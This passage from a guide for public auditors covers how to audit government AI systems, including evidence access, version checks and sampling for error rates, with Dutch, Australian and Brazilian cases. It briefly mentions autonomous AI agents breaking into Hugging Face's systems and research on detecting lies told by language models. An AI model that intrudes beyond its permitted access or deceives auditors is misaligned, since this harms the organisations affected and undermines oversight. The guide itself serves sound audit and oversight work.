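Older systems may have even longer to comply. As adopted in 2024, Article 111 of the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into line, unless someone significantly changed the design sooner. An auditor applying the Act to an older system should first check the article's amended wording.

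Some parts of the Act already apply. The original bans, including the one on social scoring, took effect in February 2025. The amendments also ban AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This should help agencies that want to test their own systems.

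Suppose the invented agency is in an EU country and the auditor is examining the record matcher in December 2026. The criteria would then differ in force:

| Criterion for the invented record matcher | Where it comes from | Does it bind the agency now? | What the auditor could report if the agency falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant gets reasons when a payment stops | Administrative law | Yes | A breach of the law |
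| The agency assessed the risks to personal data | GDPR | Yes, for high-risk processing | A breach of the law |
| At most 2% of matches are wrong | The agency's business case | It is the agency's own commitment | A missed target |
| The agency measures drift | GAO's framework | No | A departure from good practice |
| The system logs events automatically | AI Act, Article 12 | Not before 2 December 2027 | A lack of preparation |

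The auditor could accurately write that the agency has a year left to comply with the AI Act and no plan for doing so. If the auditor wrote instead that the agency "breaks the AI Act" because it keeps no logs, the ministry could easily show that this was wrong, and readers might then doubt the rest of the report. The lack of logs may also break a rule that applies today, because an agency that can't reconstruct why it stopped a payment will struggle to give the claimant reasons.

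Older laws can be specific about how decisions must be explained. The Office of the Auditor General of Norway points out that the country's Public Administration Act requires the grounds for an individual decision to include the rules and the facts behind it. Citing only a model's high score would meet neither requirement.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

In 2022 the Dutch court became one of the first SAIs to use such a framework on a range of systems in current use. It used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. It looked for algorithms with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and it sought a mix of policy areas and types of algorithm.

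Some of the nine algorithms helped officials do their work, for example by sending traffic fines to the right address. Others automated part of a decision, such as whether someone should get housing benefit or was medically fit to drive. The housing benefit algorithm pays out automatically if an application clearly meets all the conditions, and an official reviews all other applications.

Six of the nine failed at least one basic requirement, and those used by the police, the migration directorate of the justice ministry and the National Office for Identity Data failed several.

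The migration directorate and the identity office had both outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm correctly assessed the quality of passport photographs. The court warned that this could lead to discrimination. For instance, the office might not find out if the software rejected photographs of people with darker skin more often. The office had not assessed the consequences for data protection either.

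The police used their Criminality Anticipation System to forecast where and when incidents were likely. The court found that the police had not checked the system for bias. It did not establish whether the forecasts were biased, which would have required the auditors to test them.

Access control was the most common failure. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. These were presumably the same six that failed overall, since an organisation that met every requirement would have known. For three of them (the enterprise agency, the benefits department of the tax administration and the Social Insurance Bank), the Netherlands Court of Audit's summary describes only problems in IT general controls, which an auditor with no training in AI could have found.

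The three algorithms that passed met a set of basic requirements, most of which concern how an organisation manages an algorithm, so passing does not guarantee that their decisions were correct.

The audit also included a warning about switching algorithms off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer alerts about possible misuse. An auditor who recommends withdrawing a system should compare it with what would replace it.

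### Does AI need new audit methods?

Auditors disagree about how far their existing methods apply to AI. As the first section described, Beckstrom sees AI as an IT system and therefore familiar to auditors. He compares auditing an AI system's development to auditing any other project, where auditors ask whether the agency had a clear goal and whether it can maintain the model once the consultants leave. The Swiss guide, by contrast, states that an AI application has a fundamentally different life cycle from ordinary software.

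The guide's main reason is that AI models continuously adapt to new data. This is true of some systems but seems too strong as a general description. Many models, including the one in the guide's recruitment example, stay fixed until somebody retrains them. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit found no fully self-learning algorithms among the dozens that ministries and agencies submitted. Elsewhere the guide gives a better reason, drift, which can affect a model that nobody has changed.

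In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. The Swiss guide tells auditors to combine it with existing methods such as project audits. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Audit of the synergies in the use of artificial intelligence* (2025) examined 21 chatbot solutions in the federal administration. It looked at whether the projects could share work and had brought the expected benefits, which are ordinary performance audit questions. Beckstrom's own office accepts that AI carries larger risks than traditional software in testing and maintenance, because a model's performance can change over time.

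To test both views, suppose the invented agency uses a simple model for housing claims. The model adds up points for eight facts about each claim, using weights fitted to past cases, and flags 5,000 claims a year. Beckstrom's approach works well at first, because the auditor can check who has access, read all eight weights and see from the change log that nobody has altered the program for two years.

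A clean change log could mislead here, though it is reassuring with ordinary software, because this program can get worse at finding errors without being changed. Suppose the rules on rent changed a year ago, and the share of flagged claims in which officials find errors has since fallen from 20% (1,000 claims) to 12% (600 claims). A rule-based program can go out of date too, but the auditor can usually see that by comparing its rules with the new law. The auditor couldn't see this decline by reading the eight weights, and so has to measure results over time, which takes one extra test that can be done in a spreadsheet.

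The letter summariser is harder for both views. Suppose it runs on a supplier's generative model. The familiar checks still matter, such as who can edit the agency's instructions to the model and whether the supplier must announce new versions. But the supplier may replace the model without any entry appearing in the agency's change log. If the new version omits an important fact from 4% of summaries, up from 1%, the number of faulty summaries rises from 6,000 to 24,000 a year.

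An IT auditor would reasonably call this an untested software update and say the agency should rerun its tests whenever the supplier changes the model. But summaries are hard to test because there is no single expected answer to compare them with. Neither a standard IT audit nor the Swiss guide explains how to decide which omissions count as errors.

The Swiss life cycle doesn't fit the summariser very well either. Its development phase includes questions about whether the training data are representative and were checked for bias, but the supplier has already developed the system and may not share those details. The Swiss guide says only that priorities may shift for third-party products. The Norwegian framework handles this better, because it replaces design and development with procurement and possible customisation when a supplier built the system.

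So the Swiss office is right that auditors need something new, though the main thing they lack is a way to judge output that has no single correct form. Beckstrom is right about where to begin, because if the agency can't show which version of the summariser produced last year's summaries, the auditor can measure today's error rate but can't know whether it applies to the decisions under audit.

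## Getting access to the system and its records

To find out which version of the letter summariser the invented agency used last year, an auditor needs records that the agency or its supplier may not have kept. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, call a system auditable if outsiders can independently assess whether it meets ethical, legal and technical standards. Such an assessment requires documents, traceable data and logs. They report that developers often regard documentation as optional because it takes time and developers work on several projects at once.

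### What to ask for

The auditor's first letter should list the records needed and ask the agency to suspend any automatic deletion of logs. For the invented record matcher, which can stop benefit payments, the list might look like this:

| What to request | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Purpose and approval papers | See what problem officials wanted to solve, who approved the matcher and what error rate they accepted |
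| Contract | Find out who must keep logs, who may inspect the system and whether the supplier has to announce changes |
| Training and test data | Check where the data came from and whether they resemble current claimants' records |
| Code | Check how the program prepares the data and what it does after a match |
| Model version and settings | Identify the exact program behind a decision |
| Reported test results | Recalculate the figures that managers relied on |
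| Change log | Date each change and see who tested and approved it |
| Operating logs | Count matches and stopped payments, and rerun past cases |
| Complaints and appeals | Look for errors that the agency's own tests missed |

The list covers more than the model because a system can go wrong even if its model works well. Suppose the matcher scores each pair of records from 0 to 1 and correctly gives a doubtful pair only 0.62. If someone has set the program to stop payments at 0.6 instead of 0.9, the claimant still loses the money, and the auditor will find the cause in the settings.

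In *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) propose a scorecard for the whole system, with 56 criteria based on a literature review and an expert focus group. The criteria form a grid with rows for data, model, code and system, and columns for development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. Few audits would need all 56, but the grid can help an auditor notice, for example, that an agency has sent many documents on how it developed the model but none on how it assessed the data.

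Some useful records have little to do with technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about the companies that develop the most advanced models, recommends giving auditors incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. If the benefits agency's meeting notes recorded a warning about wrong matches six months before anyone acted, the auditor could report the delay, which testing the matcher would not reveal.

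### Four levels of access

With **documents only**, the auditor can establish who approved the matcher, whether the agency tested it and whether anyone set a limit on errors, but not how often it is wrong. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that even detailed design documents don't show this. Developers can use the same training data or the same procedure and still produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, because other choices also affect the result.

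Design documents can still expose a questionable choice. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. Cen and Alur note that the company did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the formula could at least have asked why reactions were given five times the weight.

**Outcome data** are the system's past inputs and outputs and what happened next. From these, the auditor can count how many payments the matcher stopped and how many the agency later restored, by month or by group. But a wrongly stopped payment that the claimant never challenged looks the same in the data as a correctly stopped one. The data also cover only situations that have already come up.

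An auditor who can **submit test cases**, which researchers call black-box access, can test other situations. For example, the auditor could invent twins with the same surname and date of birth and see whether the matcher treats them as one person, or change the spelling of a name and see whether the result changes. Cen and Alur regard this access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it gives evidence about the actual system and the auditor can repeat the test after the developers change the model. This standard seems too strict for an audit of governance, which can rely on documents, but right for any finding about accuracy.

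Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors often need more than the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. Testers can't try every possible input, so they can miss rare failures. From outputs alone, they can't tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from a filter applied to its output. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

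With **the full model and data**, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, and trace a fault to the training records. They still need outside evidence to establish the correct answers. For example, to learn whether two records belong to the same person, someone has to check with that person or a reliable register.

### How much does deeper access help?

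Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) by training neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the networks' size, the number of queries allowed and the amount of access to the audited model's internals.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used 1,650 small models. For all but the smaller auditing networks, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

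Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's real output for a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the auditing networks did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score and the internal layers raised their average result from 0.5 (chance) to about 0.7, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

The researchers also tried to detect lies told by four large language models. With full access and the most data, their detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. Deeper access sometimes worsened the results on new kinds.

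This suggests that an SAI trying to measure a rate should ask for more test cases before asking for the model's internals. The evidence is limited, since the models in the first two tasks were small and artificial, with five inputs each. The researchers also trained the auditing networks on over a thousand models for which they knew the right answer, and no SAI would have such a set of models.

### Trade secrets, personal data and hidden training data

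Suppliers often object that an auditor could leak their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards against this. The supplier can offer an interface that runs the auditor's tests without letting anyone copy the model, or a secure room on its own premises. Confidentiality agreements can make auditors liable for leaks.

The SAI can also limit what each auditor sees. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests having general auditors read policies and finance records, while technical evaluators examine the model in a "clean room" with no outside network and no way to export data.

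Such arrangements can give the supplier too much control. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The only outside investigators were three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An SAI can reasonably let a supplier point out trade secrets in a draft, but it should choose the questions itself and have an independent person settle disputes over redactions.

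Regulators in the EU have to show that their handling of personal data is necessary and proportionate, as Cen and Alur note. An auditor can often work on the agency's own computers, with case numbers instead of names. But checking a program that matches names requires seeing the names, so a few auditors may need the full records for a sample of claimants. Removing sex or ethnic origin from the data would prevent later tests for bias.

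An agency that uses a general-purpose model, such as the one behind the invented letter summariser, can't hand over the training data because it has never seen them. The auditor can't tell whether those data included the letters used to test the model, but can avoid this problem by testing it on letters that claimants wrote after the supplier finished training. The auditor can also inspect everything the agency added, such as its instructions to the model and any filters. The auditor should state which questions remain open, such as whether the training data were representative.

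### What suppliers disclose voluntarily

Agencies often rely on what suppliers say about their own products. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks suppliers to complete it.

The researchers analysed 39 completed forms. Two of the researchers scored how much information each form contained, from 1 (little or none) to 3, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

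Suppliers did best at explaining what their systems were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". More than half of the forms (21) gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a figure without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

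The interviews help to explain this. Suppliers saw the form partly as marketing, and some feared that competitors would obtain their answers through freedom-of-information requests. Suppliers that built on another company's model often had no access to its training data, so they could not describe it.

The forms were voluntary and many were public, so an SAI with legal powers and a duty of confidentiality might get much more information. The researchers also scored how much suppliers disclosed, not whether it was true. Still, if an agency relied on such a form when it bought a system, it may have little evidence that the system works. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation with the supplier. An auditor can check whether the agency asked follow-up questions.

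### Audit rights in the contract

An agency has the most influence over a supplier before it signs. The Dutch migration directorate and identity office, which outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what, had given up much of that influence. For the invented letter summariser, useful clauses would require the supplier to:

- let the SAI, and not only the agency, inspect the system, its logs and its test results, including any that subcontractors hold
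- announce new versions in advance and keep the old one available for testing for an agreed period
- provide a test copy that behaves like the live system, with enough free queries for an audit
- record the version behind each output, and hand over the logs in a usable format when the contract ends.

An SAI's legal right to see an agency's documents may not extend to a supplier's servers, so it matters that the supplier's contract names the SAI as having access. If only the agency can inspect the system, the SAI has to rely on the agency it is auditing to collect the evidence.

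A large supplier of general-purpose models may refuse such terms to a single agency. A joint contract for the whole government would give the buyers more bargaining power. If the supplier still refuses, the agency has to decide whether a system that nobody can inspect is suitable for the task. Such a system may be acceptable for giving out office opening hours, but much less so for stopping benefits.

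### Checking the version

An auditor who has tested one version of a system can't assume that the agency uses the same one. If a supplier built the record matcher and the agency runs it on its own servers, the auditor can compare the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of the tested files with those of the files on the servers. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code.

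The auditor watches an administrator calculate the live model's fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of the test copy and the version that managers approved. The auditor does the same for the code and settings, because lowering the cut-off for stopping payments would not change the model's fingerprint.

This shows only what the agency is running that day. To cover the whole year, the auditor can draw 1,000 past cases at random from the logs and run them through the test copy. If 988 results match the logged ones and the other 12 all date from one week in June, the agency probably ran something different that week, and the reason should be in the change log.

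A small sample could easily miss such a difference. If two versions disagree on one case in 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 random cases will show no disagreement (0.995^100). With 1,000 cases, the chance is below 1%.

The letter summariser runs on the supplier's computers, so the auditor has no file to fingerprint. The supplier's logs may show which version produced each summary, but the supplier could change the model without changing the version name. As an extra check, the agency could run the same 500 letters through the summariser every month and have people count the faulty summaries. If the share of faulty summaries rose from 1% to 4%, the count would rise from about 5 to about 20, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 letters, it would rise from none or one to about two, which could easily be due to chance.

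Cen and Alur's claim that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice holds only if the queries reach the live system and the answers come back unaltered. In the later experiments by Goyal and colleagues, swapped answers were undetectable from the predictions alone. So the auditor should submit test cases the way officials submit real ones, after agreeing with the agency how to stop the tests from triggering payments or letters.

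### Re-running a reported figure

Suppose the matcher's supplier tested 5,000 matches and reported that 98.4% were right. That would meet the target in the agency's business case, which allows at most 2% to be wrong. To reproduce the figure, the auditor needs the same test data, the correct answers, the model version, the settings and the script that calculated the result.

The auditor runs the test and also gets 98.4%, but notices that the script leaves out 300 matches that staff could not confirm as right or wrong. The supplier had counted 4,625 right out of the remaining 4,700. Depending on how many of the 300 were right, the share of all 5,000 matches that were right could be anywhere from 92.5% to 98.5%. The supplier's arithmetic was correct, but the test doesn't show that the matcher meets the target, because at least 275 of the 300 unconfirmed matches would have to be right.

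Attempts to reproduce a figure can also fail because the old data or software is missing. Australia's tax office kept past versions of its models' code, but told auditors it had to balance keeping data for reproducibility against deleting data it no longer needed. For one model, it had not recorded which versions of third-party software it had used.

### The audit of the Australian Taxation Office

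Those details come from *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), an audit by Australia's SAI, the Australian National Audit Office. The auditors concluded that the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI were only partly effective. They worked mainly from documents and looked at governance, while their office builds the skills for more technical audits.

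In May 2024 the tax office was using 43 AI models it had built itself. In August, 32 of them (74%) had no completed data ethics assessment. The auditors put this figure at the front of their report, but it overstates the number of clear breaches, because the assessment became mandatory only in January 2022, and only for new or significantly changed work.

Twelve of the 22 models introduced since then had no assessment. Two older models also had none, although the tax office accepted that they had changed significantly, so there were 14 clear breaches. Another 18 older models had no assessment, and whether they needed one depends on what counts as a significant change. The auditors thought the tax office's interpretation was narrower than its own guidance.

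The auditors then examined the 14 models that the tax office had put into use between July 2023 and May 2024:

| What the auditors looked for | What they found for the 14 models |
|---|---|
| Current planning documents with evidence of approval | 1 model had them |
| Evidence that staff assessed bias and fairness during development | None |
| Performance benchmarks to meet before launch | None |
| Technical measures for monitoring performance | 1 model had them |
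| Separation between the people who built a model and those who put it into use | Missing for 2 models |

Some records were unreliable as well as incomplete. The 14 models had 33 design documents, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had approved 15 of them. Yet staff had signed checklists stating that all 33 had been "reviewed and accepted" before launch. An auditor who had seen only the checklists would have reported that this control worked.

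The tax office also received regular reports on its cloud provider's security controls, but nobody there reviewed them for two years. An agency can use such reports when it can't inspect a supplier itself, but an auditor should check that the agency reviews them.

The tax office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one to set requirements for reproducibility and auditability. It planned to have a full register of its models, with performance monitoring, by December 2026.

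### When the records do not exist

The Australian National Audit Office concluded that the gaps impaired the tax office's ability to demonstrate that its models were fair, but it did not conclude that the models were biased. A missing record is evidence about how well an organisation controls its system, but on its own it doesn't prove that the system makes mistakes.

Suppose the invented benefits agency has no test results for the record matcher. The auditor can report that the agency stopped 20,000 people's payments in a year without knowing how often the matcher was wrong. If the auditor called the matcher inaccurate, the agency could later test it and might prove the auditor wrong. The lack of recorded errors isn't evidence that the matcher works, either.

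The auditor should also find out why a record is missing. If the agency never tested the matcher, the auditor should ask why managers approved it. If staff ran a test and lost the results, the agency has a record-keeping problem. Australia's tax office had this kind of problem when it could not find advice on AI governance that its internal auditors had reported giving. If the supplier has the results and refuses to share them, the contract may be at fault, and the auditor has to tell readers which questions the refusal left unanswered.

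Sometimes the auditor can make up for missing tests. Suppose the auditor checks a random sample of 400 stopped payments against reliable records and finds that 36 (9%) were stopped because of a wrong match. That is far above the 2% in the agency's business case, which is evidence that the matcher makes too many errors. The lack of tests would help explain why nobody at the agency had noticed.

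## Testing whether outputs are correct

An auditor who reports that wrong matches caused 9% of stopped payments will have to defend that figure. The agency can ask what the auditor counted as wrong, how the auditor knew the truth about each payment and why 400 payments represent the other 19,600. It is best to settle these questions before seeing any results, because knowing the count makes it tempting to adjust a definition.

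Suppose the invented benefits agency starts to decide claims for a heating allowance automatically. A machine-learning model reads each application and the agency's records and judges whether the household qualifies. The system then approves or refuses the claim without involving an official. In one year it makes 100,000 decisions:

| Invented heating allowance | Decisions | Wrong decisions | Share wrong |
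|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 90,000 | 1,400 | 1.6% |
| Refusals | 10,000 | 1,600 | 16% |
| All | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% |

The agency knows only the number of decisions, and the auditor has to estimate the rest.

The system is right 97% of the time, but 16% of the households it refuses should have received the money. Overall accuracy is high because the system approves nine households for every one it refuses, and most approvals are correct. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would miss the mistaken refusals. The National Audit Office warns that developers of machine-learning models often concentrate on particular numeric measures and neglect other requirements, such as fairness.

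The ministry might also point out that the system refused only 1,600 of the 90,200 households that qualified, or 1.8%. That figure is also correct, but it measures the risk of a wrong refusal for an eligible household that is about to apply. Once a household has a refusal letter, there is a 16% chance that the letter is wrong.

### Deciding what counts as wrong

A benefits system makes an error when it refuses someone who qualifies, approves someone who doesn't, or awards the wrong amount. Brazil's national social security institute, the INSS, grants many pensions and other benefits automatically. In a June 2026 ruling, Brazil's SAI, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), found that the system uses only the data it treats as valid and ignores records with unresolved problems. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) explains that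 claimants can therefore get less than they would if someone told them about the problem and let them correct it. An auditor who counted every approval of an eligible person as correct would miss these underpayments.

A correct calculation based on wrong information is also hard to classify. Internal auditors at the INSS reviewed 261 automated refusals and found that 110 (42%) arose from details that applicants had typed into extra fields on the form. These details conflicted with the applicants' attachments or with the institute's records. The program may have processed the entries as designed, but some of these applicants may have qualified. The internal auditors blamed poor communication with applicants.

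For each case, the auditor can record whether the system applied the rules correctly to the data it had and whether the person got what the law provides. If the system applied the rules correctly but the result was wrong, the agency probably needs to fix the form rather than the model. For the heating allowance, the auditor counts a decision as wrong if the household should have had a different result, given the facts the agency had or should have asked for.

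### Finding the correct answer

Some questions have one right answer in law. If an allowance is a fixed sum per child, the auditor can recalculate the amount for every claim instead of a sample. Other questions take judgement, such as whether two adults at one address form a single household. For these, the auditor needs qualified staff to reassess a sample of claims.

These reviewers should not have worked on the system, and they should see the whole file except the system's decision. A reviewer who knows that the system refused a claim may look for reasons to agree. Mixing approvals and refusals in random order also helps, because reviewers could guess the decisions if the files were grouped by result.

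Reviewers make mistakes too, and these distort the measured error rate most when the system makes few errors. Of the approvals, 1.6% are really wrong, but if reviewers wrongly rejected 2% of the correct ones, they would report an error rate of about 3.5%. A second reviewer should therefore decide some of the claims independently, including some on which the first reviewer agreed with the system. Rechecking only the disagreements would remove false alarms but leave the errors that the first reviewer overlooked.

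Ground truth from later events, such as successful appeals, takes less work to collect but is usually incomplete. If only one in five of the wrongly refused households appeals and wins, the agency will overturn 320 of its 10,000 refusals and could report an error rate of 3.2% instead of 16%.

Later events can also depend on the decision. Suppose a probation officer supervises someone closely because a program rated that person a high risk for reoffending, and the supervision prevents a crime. The risk score then looks too high, even if it was right about what would have happened without the supervision.

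### The Dutch probation service's risk scores

A single case can't show that a probability is wrong, since someone with a 20% risk of reoffending may or may not reoffend. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), which is not an SAI, faced this problem when it examined four programs that the probation service used to estimate that risk. In its February 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the inspectorate found the most faults in OXREC, which the service used more than 43,500 times a year in preparing advice for prosecutors and judges.

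Researchers at the University of Oxford built OXREC from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch service adopted it in 2018, the developers tested it on data from 2011 and 2012 about 15,401 Dutch people, comparing the scores with what those people went on to do.

The first is ranking, usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. OXREC's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, which the inspectorate classes as limited.

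The other part is calibration. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people with a score of 20% will reoffend. OXREC's scores were far too high for the Dutch group, so the developers scaled everyone's score down. That corrected the average score but could not improve the ranking, because everyone stayed in the same order.

The developers had tested the formula but not the software that the probation service later used. When the inspectors read the code and its version history, they found that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners since 2018. It therefore gave prisoners scores that were too low and everyone else scores that were too high. It also used a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug problems when predicting reoffending in general. Recalculating a few cases by hand in 2018 would probably have exposed the swap.

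The service had also left out two of the original variables. It treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so people with such an illness got scores that were too low. It gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners with such a background. Of the remaining 13 variables, 11 were defined differently than in the Swedish data. For example, voluntary work counted as having a job.

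To measure the effect of the software faults and the missing variables, the inspectors created all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the intended formula and once as the service's software did it:

| Risk category from the service's software | Reoffending in general | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as with the intended formula | 78.8% | 94.2% |
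| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

This is strong evidence that the software was faulty, but weaker evidence about its effect on people, because the simulation weights every combination equally and real suspects are not spread evenly across them. If most suspects had never been in prison, the swap would have raised most of their scores, and categories that were too high might have been more common than the table suggests.

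In the simulation, "correct" also means only that the category matches the one the intended formula would have given. That formula had limited predictive power in the Netherlands, so the software's category could sometimes have been closer to what the person later did.

Summaries of the report lost these distinctions. The inspectorate's own press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), states that about a quarter of recommendations had a wrong risk assessment. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the system is wrong 20% of the time. But the inspectors did not examine how much the scores influenced the service's recommendations. Recalculating the scores of real past cases with the intended formula would show how many people got the wrong category. Comparing the original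 and recalculated scores with later convictions would show whether the intended formula predicted them better.

The probation service has stopped using the tools, according to DutchNews.nl. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found no software faults in the other three programs, which are for male sex offenders. But the service had no evidence that anyone had tested two of them on Dutch offenders, so their predictions could be poor even if their code is correct.

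### Drawing the sample

If the auditor of the heating allowance picks 100 of the 100,000 decisions at random, only about ten will be refusals. Although 16% of refusals are wrong, a random sample of ten has a 17% chance of including no wrong ones (0.84 to the tenth power). In that case, the auditor might praise a system that wrongly refuses 1,600 households a year.

Sampling each type of decision separately is better. The auditor randomly samples 400 refusals and 400 approvals, and reviewers find that 64 of the refusals (16%) and six of the approvals (1.5%) were wrong. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is between about 13% and 20% for refusals and between 0.6% and 3.2% for approvals.

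The auditor should apply each sample's error rate to its own group, which gives about 1,600 wrong refusals and 1,350 wrong approvals, or just under 3% of all decisions. Adding the two samples together would give 70 errors in 800 decisions, or 8.8%. That rate is too high because refusals, which are wrong more often, make up half the sample but only a tenth of the decisions.

If the auditor expects to find no errors and only wants to confirm that the rate is below some limit, a smaller sample may be enough. Suppose the limit is p. If the true error rate were exactly p, the chance that n random decisions were all right would be (1 − p) to the power n. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives:

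n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5%, the result is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 cases. A 2% limit requires 149 cases, and a 1% limit requires 299. The auditor needs a separate sample for each type of decision they want to draw a conclusion about, so testing both refusals and approvals against a 5% limit takes 59 of each.

The rule applies only if the reviewers find no errors, and a good system can easily fail such a test. If 2% of decisions were wrong, which is within a limit of 5%, a sample of 59 would contain at least one error about 70% of the time. A single error is therefore not evidence that the rate is above the limit.

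An auditor who is willing to accept one error needs 93 cases to test against an error-rate limit of 5%, and has to decide this in advance. If the auditor instead starts with 59 cases and extends the sample to 93 only after finding an error, a system whose true error rate is 5% gets two chances to pass and will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

### Comparing the result with a limit

The tolerable error rate is the highest rate the auditor can accept without changing the conclusion. It may differ between types of decision, because a wrong refusal can leave a family without heating, while a wrong approval costs public money that the agency may partly recover.

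Suppose the agency's business case allows 5% of refusals and 2% of approvals to be wrong. The range for refusals starts at 13%, far above the limit, so the auditor can report that the system fails. The range for approvals, 0.6% to 3.2%, includes the limit, so the auditor can't conclude whether approvals meet the target, even though the estimate of 1.5% is below it. Because the true rate of 1.6% is so close to 2%, settling this would probably take a sample of well over 2,000 approvals. An auditor might reasonably report the range and spend the time finding out why so many refusals are wrong.

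### Comparing the system with officials

An error rate of 16% for refusals sounds bad, but the officials who decided these claims before may have done no better. Suppose the auditor finds good evidence of how they would have decided the same 100,000 claims:

| Invented heating allowance | Officials | System |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 (20%) | 1,600 (16%) |
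| Wrong approvals | 5,800 | 1,400 |
| All wrong decisions | 6,800 | 3,000 |

The system makes fewer than half as many errors, and its refusals are more often correct. But it refuses twice as many claims, so it wrongly refuses 600 more households, an increase that a report giving only percentages would not show.

The share of claims refused also rose in Brazil, where the CGU, the government's internal control body, linked the increase to the introduction of automated analysis at the INSS. The CGU saw a high risk that new refusal rules would lead to wrong automated decisions. A higher refusal rate does not prove that more refusals are wrong, because officials may have been too generous before, so someone has to check a sample of the refusals.

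The TCU did so and found, according to the news agency Folhapress, that 10.94% of the refusals the system issued automatically between January and May 2024 were wrong, compared with 13.2% of refusals by staff in 2023. Aroldo Cedraz, the minister in charge of the case at the TCU, judged the volume of errors to be above the acceptable limit.

These figures don't show that the system is better than staff at deciding the same claims. The samples come from different periods, and the TCU noted that automation tends to leave the harder cases to staff. A fairer test would give staff a random set of the claims the system decides, without showing them its decisions, and have independent reviewers judge both sets of decisions.

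The automated figure may also be too low. Another 28.64% of the automated refusals had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal. If all of those refusals were wrong, the rate would be almost 40%. The audit also left out several kinds of claim, including disability benefits, for lack of staff and time.

The INSS replied that about 92% of its decisions are right. Its quality reviewers had examined nearly 30,000 cases in a year and upheld the final decision in 91.8% of them, including cases that needed adjustment. That figure seems to cover both approvals and refusals, so it could be accurate without contradicting the TCU, just as the invented agency's 97% is.

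Imenes (2025), writing in the newspaper *Correio da Manhã*, wrongly added the TCU's two percentages to get 24.14%. The percentages are shares of different groups, so the rate for all the refusals combined must lie between 10.94% and 13.2%.

### Errors that nobody looks for

In the heating-allowance test, the auditor can pick any decision and have someone decide it again. An agency's own records seldom cover all types of case so evenly. With the claim-scoring model from the first section, for example, officials check only the 50,000 claims it flags. The model's precision, the share of flagged claims that contain errors, is 20%.

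The officials' records can't show the model's recall (the share of all wrong claims that it flags), because nobody checked the other 950,000 claims. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which the system's choices determine which cases people check. An analyst who assumed that the unchecked claims were right would calculate a recall of 100%, however many errors the model had missed. If developers made the same assumption when training the next version, they would train it to miss the same kinds of error.

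The remedy is a random control group. Suppose officials also check 1,000 claims drawn at random from those the model did not flag, and find 32 errors. That suggests that the model missed about 30,000 wrong claims and that its recall is about 25%. Allowing for chance, the recall could be between 19% and 32%. This range is wide, but even at the top of it the model misses most errors. The extra checks add only 2% to the officials' work.

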